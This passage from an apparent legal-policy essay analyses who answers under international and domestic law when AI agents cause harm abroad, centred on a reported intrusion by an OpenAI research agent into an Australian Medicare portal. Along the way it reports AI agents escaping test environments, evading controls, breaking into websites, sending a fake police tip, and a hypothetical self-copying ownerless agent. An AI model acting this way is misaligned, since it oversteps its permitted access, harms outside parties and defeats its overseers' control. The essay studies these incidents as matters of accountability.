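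On the known facts, Australia could not meet this test, because no government ordered the intrusion. A government does not control a particular operation just because it regulates the company or buys its products. Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, points out in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that if the same hack had come from a Russian or Chinese company, Australia would have assumed that a government had chosen to do it. A court would not accept that assumption without the same proof of instructions or control.

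Even a government contract might not change the result. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives a private party lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. If an American agency had hired OpenAI to research medical spending and the agent had then broken into the portal, Australia could still struggle to attribute the intrusion to the United States. Attribution would be much easier if the agency's own staff had run the agent, because a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their authority. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, applies this rule to AI that states deploy themselves. He argues that the state should answer for effects that were reasonably foreseeable when it deployed the system, whatever it intended. His argument depends on a state having decided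 to deploy the system, which no government did in the Medicare case.

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes a state's own act if the state later acknowledges and adopts it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, so the court held that it had become an act of the Iranian state. Silence or a sympathetic remark is not enough. To adopt the intrusion, the American government would have had to do something like defend it as its own research and insist on keeping the files, and there is no sign that it did.

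### The right that an intrusion would violate

Even with attribution, Australia would need to show that the intrusion violated one of its rights, most likely sovereignty. States disagree about whether entering a foreign computer system without permission is enough to violate sovereignty. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains the disagreement by governments' competing interests, since a strict rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also restricts its own operations abroad. France and the African Union treat unauthorized access as a violation. Britain, by contrast, has held since 2018 that sovereignty creates no separate rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention in another state's affairs.

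The ban on intervention would not help Australia either, because intervention has to be coercive, and an agent looking for figures on medicines was not trying to force Australia to do anything. *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, describes an invented scenario in which a foreign defense ministry disables the websites of a country's tax office and company regulator, which stops a tax reform. The department considers even this only a possible violation, depending on the economic damage and how far the government lost control of its policy.

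In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem assumes that the sovereignty rule exists and asks how it would apply to AI. She starts from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of international law in cyberspace, under which a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with its inherently governmental functions. The Medicare intrusion is a weak example of both. The agent wrote a small file to a server in Australia, but it apparently damaged nothing, and there is no report that it stopped the agency's work.

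Van Benthem also asks whether a state can violate sovereignty without intending to. She imagines a state's defensive AI system mounting an operation against another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. If the rule required intent, accidents by AI agents would almost never violate it, however much harm they did. The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent, so whether it is required depends on the obligation. Marques favors objective tests because an opaque system may not leave the information needed to reconstruct anyone's intention. His argument is persuasive, although it draws mainly on the law on the use of force, where courts already look at the scale and effects of an attack.

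### The duty to prevent harm

The case for relying on existing law is much stronger when it concerns the government's own failures. In *Trail Smelter*, an important early case, an arbitration tribunal ruled for the United States in 1941. Sulfur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had been damaging farms and forests in Washington State. The tribunal held that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. Canada had to pay compensation, and the tribunal set operating limits for the smelter. The tribunal did not examine how careful Canada had been, partly because the two governments had agreed in advance which questions it would decide. The case is therefore better evidence that the duty exists than of how much care it requires.

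*Corfu Channel* (1949) is the main authority on what a state must know. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible. Albania had watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania's control of its territory did not by itself prove that it knew, but the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because a foreign state often cannot get direct proof. Australia would have the same difficulty with evidence held by Americans.

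In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a pulp mill that a Finnish company had built on the Uruguayan side of a shared river. The court held that due diligence means adopting suitable rules, enforcing them with some vigilance, and monitoring both public and private operators. A state must also assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that could cause significant harm across a border. The court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty obligations to notify and negotiate before authorizing the project, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution, and it awarded Argentina no compensation.

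The International Law Commission had by then put many of these duties into another set of articles, also finished in 2001, on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Under these articles, a state must require prior authorization for such activities, base its decision on a risk assessment, and notify states that may be affected. In an emergency, it must notify them without delay. The articles can cover an activity even if the chance of disastrous harm is low. The harm risked must be "significant", which means more than detectable but not necessarily serious.

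The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which is a major limitation for software. They would probably cover an agent that opened the gates of a foreign dam, but not one that read a list of file names. They are also not a treaty, so a state could accept the general duty to prevent harm while denying that it must license anyone.

In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court said that a state can breach its duty by failing to adopt the rules and laws needed to limit the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction. The state is then responsible for its own failure to regulate, not for the emissions themselves. The court also expected more care from states because the threat was so serious. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but its reasoning would fit AI agents well, since in both cases governments permit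 a private industry whose risks reach other countries.

A breach of this duty does not always lead to compensation. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the court found that Serbia was not responsible for the killings at Srebrenica but had violated its duty to try to prevent genocide. It awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that meeting that duty would have averted the genocide. Australia could face the same problem if it cannot show that the United States would have caught the intrusion with better supervision.

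### What the United States owed Australia

To succeed, Australia would have to show that the United States knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, had the capacity to act on it, and failed to take reasonable measures. Capacity would be the easiest of these to show, because OpenAI is an American company and the American government can inspect it, make laws for it and punish it.

Foreseeability is harder to establish for June. There was little public evidence then that a developer's own research agent would break into someone else's systems, although experts had been warning about agents for some time and companies had published examples of bad behavior in tests. In July, two OpenAI models got out of a confined test environment, and eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that their developers had not anticipated this. If the developers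 did not expect it, a court might hesitate to say that the government should have. OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website that spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, but the incident did not become public until September.

A court could still decide that the general risk was foreseeable. A regulator would have an obvious reason to ask about giving a capable model internet access and weaker safeguards, even if nobody could predict which website the model would enter. The court would then ask what the United States had done. It had a law against computer hacking, but that law targets people who intentionally access computers without authorization, so it is a poor fit for an intrusion that nobody intended. The Biden administration had issued an executive order on AI standards in 2023, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out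 that its scope was limited and that the Trump administration revoked it.

After July, no government could plausibly deny knowing that research agents might attack outside systems. *They can book trips and manage work projects* (Chesterman, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that month that highly capable systems had evaded technical controls during cybersecurity evaluations. The break-in at Hugging Face was also public by then. This does not help Australia much with the June intrusion, because a court would judge the United States by what was foreseeable when it happened.

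It does make the later delay in telling Australia harder to excuse. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, holds OpenAI responsible for notifying the government once the company knew. The United States would have had a similar duty under *Corfu Channel* if its officials had known, but there is no public evidence that they did. Australia would have to argue that, after July, the United States should have ordered AI companies to search their records for foreign victims and report them. This would have been a modest demand, since OpenAI was already searching its own records. But a court might not blame a government for failing to issue such an order within a few weeks.

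The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also limits due diligence in cyberspace to operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for it. Harm limited to some file names and an extra test file is unlikely to qualify. Australia therefore probably had no good claim against the United States over the intrusion, and only a weak one over the delay. Its claim would be much stronger if an American company's agent shut down an Australian hospital in 2027. The United States would then have to show what it had done since July 2026 to make such an accident less likely.

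### Applying existing law to AI agents

Before any of these incidents, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, had argued for using existing law. Its September 2025 policy brief, *AI Agents & Global Governance*, covers international law, voluntary norms and accountability bodies that were not designed for AI but apply to it.

*Governing AI Agents Globally*, the organization's summary of the brief in Just Security, says international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The duty would protect foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign states, and it would cover malfunction and misuse. Because the duty includes development, it would reach internal research like OpenAI's. The summary recommends testing before and after deployment, systems to detect failures,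 limits on what agents can do, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. These recommendations could help a court decide what a reasonable government should have required, although the organization addresses them to companies as well as governments.

The organization qualifies its claim with "arguably" and acknowledges gaps in existing law. An agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, whereas agents may behave unpredictably. The brief also lists weak enforcement and unclear liability as remaining problems. The organization argues that governments should use and strengthen existing law rather than overlook it in favor of new institutions.

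### From the right to life to a duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment, and combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats by private actors as well as from killing by the state. Experts disagree about the risk of extinction but few can rule it out, so Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must act now.

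The first step is open to serious doubt. Many environmental treaties contain the precautionary principle, but in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general or customary law. The organization's appeal body had earlier found the principle's status even less settled outside environmental law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, whom Druzin and colleagues cite, thinks that in general international law it applies only to the environment. They acknowledge these opposing sources, mostly in footnotes.

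Even where the precautionary principle applies, it may allow regulation without requiring it. For instance, a government could use it to defend a ban on a risky AI product against a trade complaint without being obliged to impose the ban. Druzin and colleagues rely on the 2011 seabed opinion, in which the Law of the Sea Tribunal made precaution part of due diligence where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also suggest that developers should have to prove their products safe. In *Pulp Mills*, however, the court held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it.

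The argument from the right to life is stronger. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities, including their "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". It has done so for waste sites and reservoirs, where people lived close to an obvious physical danger. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also expects states to act on reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. In the committee's view, this can include "continuous supervision" of private bodies, which is almost the wording of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

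But these bodies have not ruled on anything like extinction by AI. In one case that Druzin and colleagues cite, Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia was not protecting them from rising seas. The committee considered risks 10 to 15 years away, but its majority did not find a violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. (It did find violations of other rights.) A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on a superintelligence that nobody has built yet.

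Human rights duties are also harder to apply to the United States when the victims are abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has advised that a state can be responsible for serious harm abroad from activities on its territory, but the United States has never joined the treaty that the court interprets. It is a party to the International Covenant, but it has long denied that the covenant protects people outside its territory. European judgments do not bind it.

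The argument does show that states which accept these precedents may need to regulate AI agents that could kill people, whether or not extinction is likely. An agent that controls medical equipment or part of a power grid would be a much easier case than the one Druzin and colleagues chose. But the Medicare breach endangered nobody's life, so Australia has no claim over it under this argument.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

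The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 European states, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, and Australia and the United States took part in the negotiations.

A state that joins the treaty must apply the treaty's obligations to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must address the risks, but it may either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. This compromise leaves each government a lot of freedom in how it regulates the companies that build most AI agents.

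States must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. According to the official explanatory report, which Druzin and colleagues quote, everyone responsible for an AI system, public or private, must be subject to rules that make it possible to assign responsibility. This concerns responsibility under domestic law. The convention does not make a state pay another state for what its own companies do, and it has no equivalent of Article VI's rule on national activities.

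The convention might not cover the Medicare breach at all. It excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's model was not public, and the agent seems to have reached no personal data. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, but signing alone does not make a state a party.

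### Objections

Some governments deny that international law obliges them to exercise due diligence in cyberspace. In statements that the UN published in 2021, the United States said it had not found enough state practice, or enough evidence that states considered themselves legally bound, to support a general duty of due diligence. Britain thought there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace. It pointed out that states had described a similar commitment, recommended by a UN expert group in 2015, as a voluntary norm. Under that norm, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts through computer networks.

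Australia's position is more favorable but still cautious. According to a 2017 statement reproduced by DFAT, a state that knows of an "internationally wrongful act" coming from its territory, and can stop it, "should take reasonable steps" to do so. "Should" leaves room to argue that this is not a binding duty. The wording also fits private agents badly, because a company's conduct is not normally an internationally wrongful act unless it is attributable to a state. It also doesn't cover a state that was unaware but ought to have known. To argue that existing duties are enough, Australia would have to go beyond what its own statement clearly supports.

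Defenders of existing law can reply that the duty in *Corfu Channel* extends beyond mines. If a state must not knowingly let people harm other states from its territory, it should make no difference that they use computers. The United States is also badly placed to reject this duty completely, because it won *Trail Smelter*. These are good arguments, but a state that consistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming may be exempt from it. The law is therefore most uncertain for the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

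Another objection is that "reasonable measures" is too vague. A government cannot easily tell whether it must license every frontier developer, require live monitoring, or only prosecute companies after harm occurs. Negligence in national law is also vague, but courts apply it by looking at known risks, the cost of precautions and what others in the same position do. Technical standards and national licensing rules could help courts make the same kind of judgment about AI. Courts could easily fault a government that did nothing, but would find it harder to judge one that had made some effort, and the technology would have changed by the time they ruled.

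The standard also varies with a state's resources. Courts expect less of a government with few technical staff, so the same agent could cause the same damage from two countries and only one of them would be in breach. This is fair to poorer states, but it leaves the victim without a claim against them.

Unforeseeable accidents are the most important gap in due diligence. Marques would narrow it by asking whether the type of harm was foreseeable, so that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented events would excuse a state. Druzin and colleagues argue that designers should bear more responsibility if they know they cannot predict a system's behavior and go ahead despite a grave risk. Both arguments are convincing for accidents that resemble earlier ones. After July 2026, a government could not call another break-in by a research agent unforeseeable just because the agent had used a new technique.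 But due diligence would give no remedy to the first victim of a new kind of failure, unless the home state had ignored a warning about it.

### What an Article VI rule would add

Much of an Article VI rule would repeat duties that states may already have. Under *Pulp Mills*, due diligence includes monitoring private operators, and the Commission's articles on prevention include prior authorization and emergency notification. Human rights law adds licensing and supervision for threats to life. If negotiators adopted the due-diligence reading of Article VI, a home state's duty would change little in substance.

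A treaty would still make the duty much easier to rely on. The United States could not join it and then deny that it had to supervise AI companies. If the treaty covered unauthorized access directly, Australia would not have to argue that principles from cases about a smelter and a minefield apply to software, or that the harm was physical or serious enough. If it set a fixed deadline for notification, Australia would also not have to show what American officials knew.

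Direct responsibility and a separate duty to pay for damage would be larger changes, because they would cover unforeseeable accidents, which due diligence does not.

Existing law applies before anyone signs a treaty, and it would still apply to states that refused to sign. A treaty should therefore state that it adds to the general duty of due diligence and does not replace it. Otherwise a government might argue that it had no duty to prevent harm that the treaty's list of prohibited conduct left out.

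## The case for holding companies liable instead of states

Under a due diligence standard, a careful government owes nothing for an accident it could not have foreseen, so the victim must seek compensation from someone else. Supporters of company liability would turn to the company first even if the government did owe something. OpenAI chose the task, the safeguards and the monitoring for the agent that entered the Medicare portal. It hopes to profit from its research, and it can easily afford the repairs. If the US government paid instead, the money would come from American taxpayers, who had no say in how OpenAI ran its experiments.

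Liability may also prevent harm. As Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains, a company that expects to pay damages has a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before it releases a model. The company can usually do this better than a regulator, because it has the model, the logs and the engineers. And victims can sue without waiting for a treaty or a licensing agency.

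### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has taken up this argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law works better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, did warn companies in October to report incidents and repair any harm.

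Several lawyers doubt that existing law does what Bessent expects. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that no one might be legally liable when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he calls for legal changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps in the law, especially for model developers. A developer may never have dealt with the victim, and it can blame the deployer that gave the agent its task. OpenAI could not blame a separate deployer for the Medicare breach, because it had both developed and deployed the agent.

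Congress is considering two proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. California already has a law, in force since January, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan 2026), though the victim must still prove the rest of the case.

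### Grounds for a claim

Negligence is the most familiar ground for holding a company liable. The victim must show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The law firm HSF Kramer expects civil claims over agents to raise fewer conceptual problems than criminal charges, since a court can examine how the company designed a test and which safeguards it left out. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) also finds AI less disruptive to existing law than many people assume. But as Hawthorne points out in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, reasonable care may not remove the risk that an agent harms outsiders. A victim cannot recover in negligence from a developer that took such care.

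Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's behavior. The victim must show that the product was defective, for example because its design was unsafe, and that the defect caused the harm. The European Union's new rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, expressly treat software as a product. They protect individuals, so they would not help a government agency. A research model that its developer has never released is also unlikely to count as a product on the market.

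Strict liability goes further, because the victim need not prove carelessness or a defect. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares developing frontier AI with keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, for which American law already imposes strict liability. Weil's 2024 essay, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also recommends strict liability, and faults American law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for seldom letting courts award punitive damages (money beyond the victim's loss). Axios reports that the choice between strict liability and a duty to take reasonable precautions remains in dispute. The two proposals in Congress differ on this question.

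A company cannot pay more than it has, so if a disaster would already bankrupt it, a disaster ten times worse would cost it no more. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes using punitive damages to charge companies for the risk of catastrophe when they cause smaller accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 minor accidents for every catastrophe, that a catastrophe costs $500 billion, and that the company and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion. If courts added $4 billion in punitive damages to each minor accident, the company would have to pay the remaining $400 billion before the catastrophe happened.

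Punitive damages of this kind would be hard to calculate, because a court would have to estimate how close a small accident came to being a disaster of a kind that has never occurred. The Institute for Law & AI thinks state courts could make the change without new legislation, though it acknowledges that people may doubt the calculation is practical. The damages would also face a constitutional problem. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $4 billion on top of a $1 million repair bill would be 4,000 times.

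The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, offers another approach. An employer is often liable for what an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer knew nothing about it. HSF Kramer notes that the same rule could make an AI company liable regardless of what anyone there knew, but that it hasn't been tested on AI agents. American law also requires both sides to consent to an agency relationship, and an AI agent cannot legally consent.

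In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong. He imagines a user telling an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform, and asks whether there are unstated limits on how the agent may do so. The same question arises when a user requests figures on medical spending, although few people would read that request as permission to enter a closed server. Employers control human agents through incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work on systems that act very fast, in large numbers, and for reasons nobody can interpret. He concludes that liability needs new technical and legal infrastructure to support it.

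Criminal law is the hardest to apply, because hacking offenses usually depend on what someone intended or knew. The basic offense in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorized. A second offense covers recklessness, but the law firm HSF Kramer thinks it would not apply to people who had no idea that their agent was attacking a computer. Although the offense includes "causing an act to be done", which might seem to cover running an agent, the firm thinks the recklessness must concern the harm from an act that someone knowingly took against a computer.

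### Charges and claims over the Medicare breach

In Australia, the relevant federal offense would probably be unauthorized access to restricted data. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), identified this offense but did not say whether anyone had committed it. An AI agent cannot legally have intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company or its staff had the intent or knowledge. Hattie expects this to be "very difficult".

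Australian prosecutors have an unusual advantage because the federal Criminal Code lets a court find that a company had the necessary intention if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offense. Evidence that managers knew their AI agents were breaking into websites and did nothing might be enough, but a single intrusion that nobody noticed would not be. The prosecutor would also have to attribute the act itself to an employee, agent or officer of the company, and "agent" here probably does not include software.

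The "failure to prevent" offense that the government is considering would avoid most of this. Australia has had such an offense for foreign bribery since 2024: a company is guilty if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery. Under an AI version, the court would examine OpenAI's safeguards instead of its state of mind. The offense would come too late for the June breach, since Parliament would be very unlikely to make it retrospective.

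A civil claim in Australia would most likely be for negligence. Services Australia could argue that a careful company would not have run a model on the live internet with reduced safeguards and poor monitoring. But the agency would struggle to recover what it spent on investigation and repairs, because the agent apparently damaged nothing and courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Strict liability would not help either, since Australia's High Court abolished the old rule for dangerous activities in 1994 and left such cases to negligence.

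The agency could also sue in California, where OpenAI is based. The main US hacking law lets victims claim compensation. They usually have to show a loss of $5,000, which can include the cost of investigating, and they must prove intentional access, as a prosecutor must. California's courts also recognize a claim for trespass to a computer, but only if the intruder damaged the computer or interfered with how it worked. A settlement would be more realistic than any of these claims.

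Information Age quoted Albanese in September as promising "legal consequences", but by early December no charge or civil claim had become public in Australia. Services Australia would not say whether it would go to the police. Toby Walsh wanted a prosecution and called the company's security "woeful". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the incident unacceptable but "relatively minor", which may explain the lack of urgency.

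On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets governments act against dangers to the community. Neither requires proof that the agent or its operator meant to hack anyone.

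California is suing OpenAI for penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organizations lost. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified. If California wins, safer testing would also protect foreign websites, but Australia would not receive the penalties.

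Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June, will test strict liability, though over harm to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges negligence and names Altman personally. A ruling on a consumer chatbot might offer little guidance on liability for an agent that attacks people who never used the product.

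### Suing across a border

The Medicare breach cost too little to be a good test of lawsuits between countries. Suppose instead that a Californian company's agent shuts down a private hospital in Melbourne, costing the hospital millions of dollars.

The hospital first needs a court that will hear the case. Australian courts can generally hear claims against foreign companies over wrongs committed in Australia, and courts elsewhere have been willing to rule on American AI. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a German court that held Google liable in June for its AI search summaries, despite Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves. Google cannot easily ignore German courts because it has a large business in Germany, but a small developer with no customers or property in Australia could ignore an Australian court.

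Suing in California would avoid that problem, but American judges can decline a case if a foreign court is more convenient. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984, the Indian government sued the American parent company in New York. The judge sent the case to India in 1986, and the company settled there three years later for $470 million, which many victims thought far too low.

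The court must then decide which country's law applies. Australian courts use the law of the place where the wrong occurred, and lawyers could argue about whether that was the server room in Melbourne or the office in San Francisco. The answer could decide the case. If Congress passed Trahan's proposal, the developer would be strictly liable under American law, whereas the hospital would have to prove carelessness under Australian law. American courts presume that federal statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress indicates otherwise, so American reforms will not automatically protect people in Melbourne. Congress should state whether foreign victims can use them.

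Tran gives an early example of these problems. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He never sued, but even this dispute over one false statement raised questions about which court should hear it and which law should apply. The hospital's case would be harder if an Australian firm had built the agent on an American model. Tran thinks the local firm's liability would be relatively clear in such cases, but the foreign developer's would be unsettled.

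Most of the evidence would be in California. The hospital would need the agent's logs, its instructions and the company's safety assessments. American federal courts can order a company to hand over documents for a foreign trial, but this takes time and the company can object. California's attorney general, who has subpoena powers and is in the same state, alleges that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the allegation is true, a foreign hospital should expect even less cooperation.

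If the hospital won in Australia, it would still have to collect, either by seizing the company's assets there or by asking a Californian court to enforce the judgment. California enforces foreign money judgments by statute if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction. The statute excludes fines and other penalties, so those imposed by Australia's planned AI regulator would mainly be effective against companies that wanted to keep doing business in Australia.

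Finally, the company must be able to pay damages. OpenAI could pay for one hospital, but a startup that rents a model might have almost nothing. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, which would give the startup a way to pay a judgment. But insurance cannot cover a catastrophe larger than insurers will accept.

Victims of a large company could probably get through these steps with enough time and good lawyers. Smaller victims might spend more on the case than they lost. Holding companies liable works best against rich, visible companies, where it is least needed because they already have reasons to protect their reputations.

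### Agents with no identifiable owner

All of these steps work only if there is someone to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue because the Hugging Face agents belonged to OpenAI. He imagines an agent called Lucy, which moves money into a digital wallet that only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and keeps running without an owner. Nobody has documented such an agent, but Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one. Lopez runs the AI Rights Institute, which promotes legal and economic frameworks for AI, so he has a stake in the problem.

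When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it could not identify the attacker or the model, and it learned who was responsible only because OpenAI came forward. An anonymous person running an open-weight model would have had no reason to come forward, and Hugging Face would have had no identifiable defendant, even though the agent had an owner.

Better tracing would help, and Srinivasan wants policymakers to require it before serious harm forces courts to improvise. In November the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, launched the Agent Name Service as a project. Lopez describes it as an attempt to do for agents what the internet's domain name system does for websites, so that people can find out who is behind them. This should work for businesses that want customers to trust their agents, but criminals would not register theirs, and a copy that had escaped would not register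 either.

Victims could instead sue whoever published the model. That would at least give them a defendant, but Axios notes that the question of who should pay for harm from open models is unresolved. A publisher cannot recall the copies or supervise their use, and strict liability for everything strangers did with them might end open publication. Negligence seems fairer, since a court could ask whether the publisher had tested for dangerous abilities before release, but it would leave some victims with no compensation.

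### Making operators pay first and pooling the rest

Nuclear power raised a similar problem of accidents too large for one company to cover. According to Tran, American firms in the 1950s hesitated to build reactors, insurers could not predict the damage, and the government did not want unlimited liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators strictly liable and required them to buy private insurance, initially up to about $50-65 million. A federal guarantee covered damage above that. Since 1975, operators have also had to contribute to a common pool if the damage from an accident exceeds one operator's insurance.

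Several European countries extend this across borders by treaty. The operator pays first, whether or not it was at fault, up to a cap that must be at least €700 million. The country where the reactor stands then adds public money, up to a total of €1.2 billion, and all the member states raise the total to €1.5 billion. Victims sue only the operator, so they need not work out whether a supplier was to blame. The treaties also settle which country's courts hear the claims and oblige the other members to enforce the judgments.

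An AI treaty could borrow most of the nuclear liability rules. It could require one company, probably the deployer, to pay victims and then let that company recover money from the developer. It should change the rule on courts so that an agent's victims can sue in their own country, because nuclear claims normally go to the country where the accident happened, which is usually the operator's.

Tran objects to spending public money on a private technology and warns that public backing may tempt companies to take more risks. According to Tran, few scholars support fully public compensation for AI harm unless the government took part in the activity or benefited directly from it. Private insurance should therefore come before public funds. Insurers, including Lloyd's of London, are already developing cover for AI, but insurance works best when harm is limited and victims can be identified.

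Companies can fund a compensation pool without taxpayers' money. The international oil pollution funds take contributions from companies that receive oil by sea and pay victims when a shipowner cannot pay in full. They can also pay for a spill from an unidentified ship if the evidence shows that it came from a tanker. A levy on large AI companies could similarly compensate victims of ownerless agents. The fund would need a way to distinguish an AI agent's attack from a human hacker's, or it would end up compensating victims of ordinary hacking too.

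Tran also examines the no-fault schemes for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines. They paid people without requiring proof that a manufacturer had been careless, and they covered countries with weak courts. A similar scheme would suit a small clinic that could not afford to sue in California. But governments had urged people to take the vaccines for everyone's benefit, whereas no government asked Services Australia to deal with OpenAI's agent.

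### Why a state duty can exist alongside company liability

Company liability still needs states, because governments have to create the pools and make insurance compulsory. The International Law Commission recognized this in its 2006 principles on compensation for hazardous activities that harm other countries. Under these principles, states should make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to hold insurance or similar security, and give foreign victims the same access to courts as their own citizens. The principles are not binding and concern physical harm, but they describe fairly well what the home state would have to do under this position.

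Space law also allows both kinds of claim. Victims may sue in the launching state's courts instead of relying on a government's claim under the Liability Convention. To prevent double recovery, a government cannot claim under the convention for damage already covered by such a suit. An AI treaty could do the same, or it could have victims seek payment from the company first and make the home state pay only what they could not collect.

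The state's duty would also correct a weakness of lawsuits. Ramakrishnan argues that liability on its own can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. OpenAI found and reported the Medicare breach itself. A company that expected to be sued over every such discovery might search its records less carefully. Its home state could counter this by requiring companies to keep logs, search them and report what they find, and by penalizing concealment more heavily than the accident itself.

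## How well national space licensing controls private operators

An Article VI rule for AI agents and a serious attempt to meet a due diligence standard would both depend on licensing. Governments have licensed private space operators for about forty years, so there is some evidence of how much control a license gives a government over a company before and after it acts.

Capurso counts almost 30 states with a law on licensing private space activities, while almost 100 states have sent something into space. Many of the states without such a law probably have only government satellites, and Capurso thinks the duty to license begins only when a state has private operators. Some of the laws are narrow. Australia's covers launches and returns but not the operation of satellites in orbit. Algeria's still reserves space activity for the state.

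The closest thing to an agreed standard is the UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on national legislation relevant to the peaceful exploration and use* (2013) of outer space, which makes eight points. A national law should:

1. cover launches, returns and the control of objects in orbit;
2. apply to activities on the state's territory and to its citizens and companies abroad, without duplicating another state's requirements;
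3. require authorization from a named authority, under clear procedures;
4. set conditions that protect people, property, the environment and other space activities;
5. provide for continuing supervision, for example through inspections or reports, with penalties;
6. keep a registry of space objects;
7. let the state recover damages from operators, and possibly require insurance;
8. keep supervision going when a satellite changes hands.

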